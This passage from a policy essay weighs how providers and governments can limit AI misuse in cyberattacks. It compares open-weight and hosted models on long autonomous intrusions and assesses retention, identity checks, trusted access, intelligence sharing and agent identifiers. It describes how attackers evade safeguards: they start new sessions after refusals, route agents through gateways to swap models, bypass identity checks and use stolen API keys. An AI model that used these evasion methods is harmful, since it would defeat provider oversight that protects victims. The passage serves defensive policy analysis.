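The most important result for agents is that GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests, but the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar weakness in Kimi K3. Models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The security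 company Irregular concludes in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the remaining gap has less to do with basic knowledge than with keeping a long operation going and adapting to setbacks.

Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences over long tasks. Suppose a hosted model gets each step right 98% of the time and an open-weight model 90%. The two are almost equally useful for a single question. But if an operation has 30 steps that must all succeed, the hosted model finishes about 55% of the time (0.98^30) and the open-weight model about 4% (0.9^30).

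Open-weight models therefore weaken a provider's control over advice more than its control over long, difficult agent work. Someone who switches to an open-weight model can get explanations that are nearly as good, but may find it much less capable of carrying out a 20-hour intrusion.

But attackers can try more than once. At 4% per attempt, the open-weight model in the example would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 35% of the time. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and the strongest hosted models in six or seven of theirs. Repeated attempts are also affordable. AISI estimated that one long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it matched or approached. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and failed attempts set off no alarms. At a well-guarded company, each clumsy attempt would give defenders another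 chance to notice the attacker.

### When an open-weight agent is good enough

A ban usually hurts an agent's user more than someone who already has the advice they wanted. This difference disappears if an open-weight model can finish the agent's work. Switching models can be quick. GTG-50020 ran one of its attack systems behind a local gateway, which can pass requests to different models. The notes that GTG-10007's agents kept between sessions could also help another model take over partway through a campaign.

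Open-weight agents are already good enough for some attacks. Johnson reports that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and gave the agent only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. Loui said that even older models with weak safeguards can work well for many attackers, who start a new session when the model refuses.

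*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet sent to users. The model did this without human help, using about $1,000 of computing.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access. Monitoring hosted agents should therefore help most against attacks on well-defended targets, which still require the best models. It helps small organisations with poor security less, because a less capable agent that nobody monitors may be enough to attack them.

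### What exists and what is still a proposal

Providers and governments can recover some of the lost view in several ways, but most of the methods in use cover only one company or one kind of customer.

| Remedy | In use | Proposed or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data | Anthropic requires it for most verified security testers | Anthropic wants some retention for advanced biology; a US Senate bill would make many agents keep records |
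| Checking users | Anthropic verifies security testers | Anthropic wants similar checks for biologists |
| Sharing intelligence | Anthropic shares findings with other companies and the authorities | FinCEN's legal protection for sharing suspicions covers financial firms, not AI providers |
| Identifying agents | Visa verifies agents that use its wallet | The US standards agency NIST is working on agents inside organisations first |
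| Restricting open weights | None of the measures above does this | The US government debated a ban and declined it, according to Mozilla |

A US ban might not have achieved much anyway. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one. A ban would have removed the weaker model, and people who had already downloaded earlier models would have kept them.

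### Keeping data for longer

How long a provider keeps data limits how much of a campaign it can investigate. GTG-50029 was active for a month. If Anthropic had discovered the campaign on its last day and kept data for only a week, investigators could have seen less than a quarter of its activity. A 30-day retention period would have preserved nearly all of it, including the names of victims who could still change their passwords.

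A provider can't use old records to stop an intrusion that takes three hours, but they are more useful against slow projects, such as months of research towards a weapon, in which no single request looks alarming. Keeping records for longer may therefore help providers police advice as much as it helps them police agents.

Storing conversations mostly burdens honest customers. A law firm may have promised its clients secrecy, and a drug company may not want another company to store its unpublished research. Stored conversations are also worth stealing. GTG-50029's search service shows what one person can do with leaked records, and a large provider's archive would contain medical worries, business plans and political opinions from millions of people.

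A provider could reduce this risk by keeping only the sessions that its monitor flags. In the earlier example with 10 million sessions, it would store about 100,000. But it would lose the ten harmful sessions that the monitor missed, which investigators would most like to find.

### Checking identities and trusted access

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. They should hinder misuse of agents more than misuse of advice, because someone who needs a model to run an agent for weeks has to pass the checks again after each ban.

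The criminal group GTG-50020 has already got round such checks elsewhere. Its bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, passed the identity checks automatically and saved the verified accounts for later. In another scheme, the group tricked people into completing a real identity check through a lookalike website and then took over their verified sessions. Criminals who use stolen API keys don't need to pass a check, because the owner has already passed any check required. The checks also make honest users give up their anonymity, and some may not have the right documents.

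Trusted-access programmes vet who gets the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview through one of these, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

That head start lasted four months. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues found that it was also good at building complete attacks without human help. Four months was enough for defenders to find many weaknesses, but finding a weakness doesn't mean everyone has installed the fix. Restricting a model can still be worthwhile if it gives defenders more time, as long as people treat the delay as temporary.

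These programmes are also targets. Anthropic reports that groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Each new partner helps with the defensive work but is also another organisation that attackers could exploit to gain access.

### Sharing intelligence

Outsiders sometimes know about misuse that a provider has missed. Anthropic discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. A user there was using Claude to produce material for a local radio station. Most of it looked like the work of an ordinary journalist, so Anthropic needed the investigators' knowledge of who was behind the station.

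Sharing information also helps when an attacker uses similar techniques on many targets. GTG-50020 did this against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. If it attacked them at an even pace, a warning from the first victim within a day would have reached about 22 companies before they were attacked, while a report published months later would have been too late for all of them.

But fast sharing leaves less time to check the facts. If every provider acts on the same mistaken warning, a legitimate security researcher could lose access to all the best models at once, instead of just one account. Companies that share warnings therefore need a way to withdraw them, and customers need somebody to appeal to. Sharing would also do little about an open-weight model that someone runs privately, except when victims can describe the attacks they have seen.

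### Identifying agents on the web

A website that suspects an attack usually can't tell whether an AI agent is behind it, or which company's model the agent uses. An agent identifier could connect the website's evidence to the provider's. It might work like this:

1. The provider gives the agent a digital identifier and records which account it belongs to.
2. The agent signs its requests to websites, banks and cloud hosts, which check the signature.
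3. If something looks wrong, the website reports the identifier to the provider.
4. The provider finds the session, reads the user's instructions and stops the agent if necessary.

The website doesn't need to learn the user's name for this to work. A bank could see that an agent was trying to open fifty accounts, and the provider could see that the user had told the agent to use invented customers. Either might have only a weak suspicion without the other's information.

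The main difficulty is getting criminals' agents to carry identifiers. When the harness runs on the user's machine, the agent's requests to websites come from that machine, so the user can remove the identifier. A provider can enforce an identifier more easily when it also runs the agent's browser. An open-weight agent has no provider to issue one, and its user could make it look like a person using a browser.

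Websites could refuse any agent without an identifier, but first they would have to distinguish agents from people. Banks and cloud hosts are in a better position, because they already require customers to have accounts. They could let an unidentified agent read a page but demand more proof before it moves money or rents a hundred computers.

Strict rules could also let whoever issues the identifiers decide which agents may use much of the web, and a small developer might struggle to get approval. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records to track its user. Using a different identifier for each website would reduce this tracking, but then only the issuer could connect an agent's activity across sites.

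### Privacy and concentrated power

All of these remedies give more information or more discretion to a small number of companies. Longer retention, verified names and agent identifiers would increase the risk of spying that Chan and colleagues warned about. A government that wanted to find the members of a political movement could demand from a provider the kind of information that GTG-50029 had to steal.

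People have good reasons to want AI that no provider can watch. AISI notes that open-weight models can run without sending data back to the developer, and that their users don't have to worry about a provider changing or withdrawing them. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal. Requiring all AI to run through a monitored service would end both uses, and the people the rule was meant to catch might ignore it.

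Under trusted access, a company that decides which defenders may use its best model also decides whose software gets examined first. Even if it chooses sensibly, the people who depend on the decision have no say in it. Public bodies could set the criteria and hear appeals, though this would slow approvals and might give governments more control over the models.

I think these burdens are easiest to justify for narrow, dangerous abilities. Asking penetration testers to prove who they are affects fairly few people and restricts work that could do great damage. Keeping every customer's conversations for years would affect nearly everyone, and attackers with a good enough open-weight model would avoid being recorded.

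### Making attacks less harmful

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience here means preparing society so that misuse fails more often or does less damage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure.

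Resilience has an important advantage over monitoring because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got the AI. Once a company has fixed a weakness in its server, the fix works against a hosted agent, an open-weight agent and a person following a chatbot's advice. The NCSC's evidence supports this approach. Its officials wrote that good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen, and that none of the weaknesses were new. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency thinks AI leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect the basics.

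The Firefox experiment is a harder case because users couldn't install a fix until Mozilla sent it. Software companies can send fixes faster, but hurried fixes can break things. Johnson reports that widespread patching of weaknesses found by AI appears to have contributed to recent outages in the United States.

Kapoor and colleagues also believe that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. That is a reason to expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, but it also makes resilience harder to achieve, because hospitals, councils and small businesses have to change. AISI describes the 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Many of the weaknesses that attackers now use have built up over decades, so a few months may not be enough for the organisations that are furthest behind.

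Resilience also protects against some harms better than others. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer, and a company can restore its files from a clean backup. Hospitals can prepare for an outbreak, but they can't undo the first infections, and a family has few defences against a relative who plans to kill them. For those harms, a warning from a provider that happened to see the conversation may still help more than any preparation by the victims.
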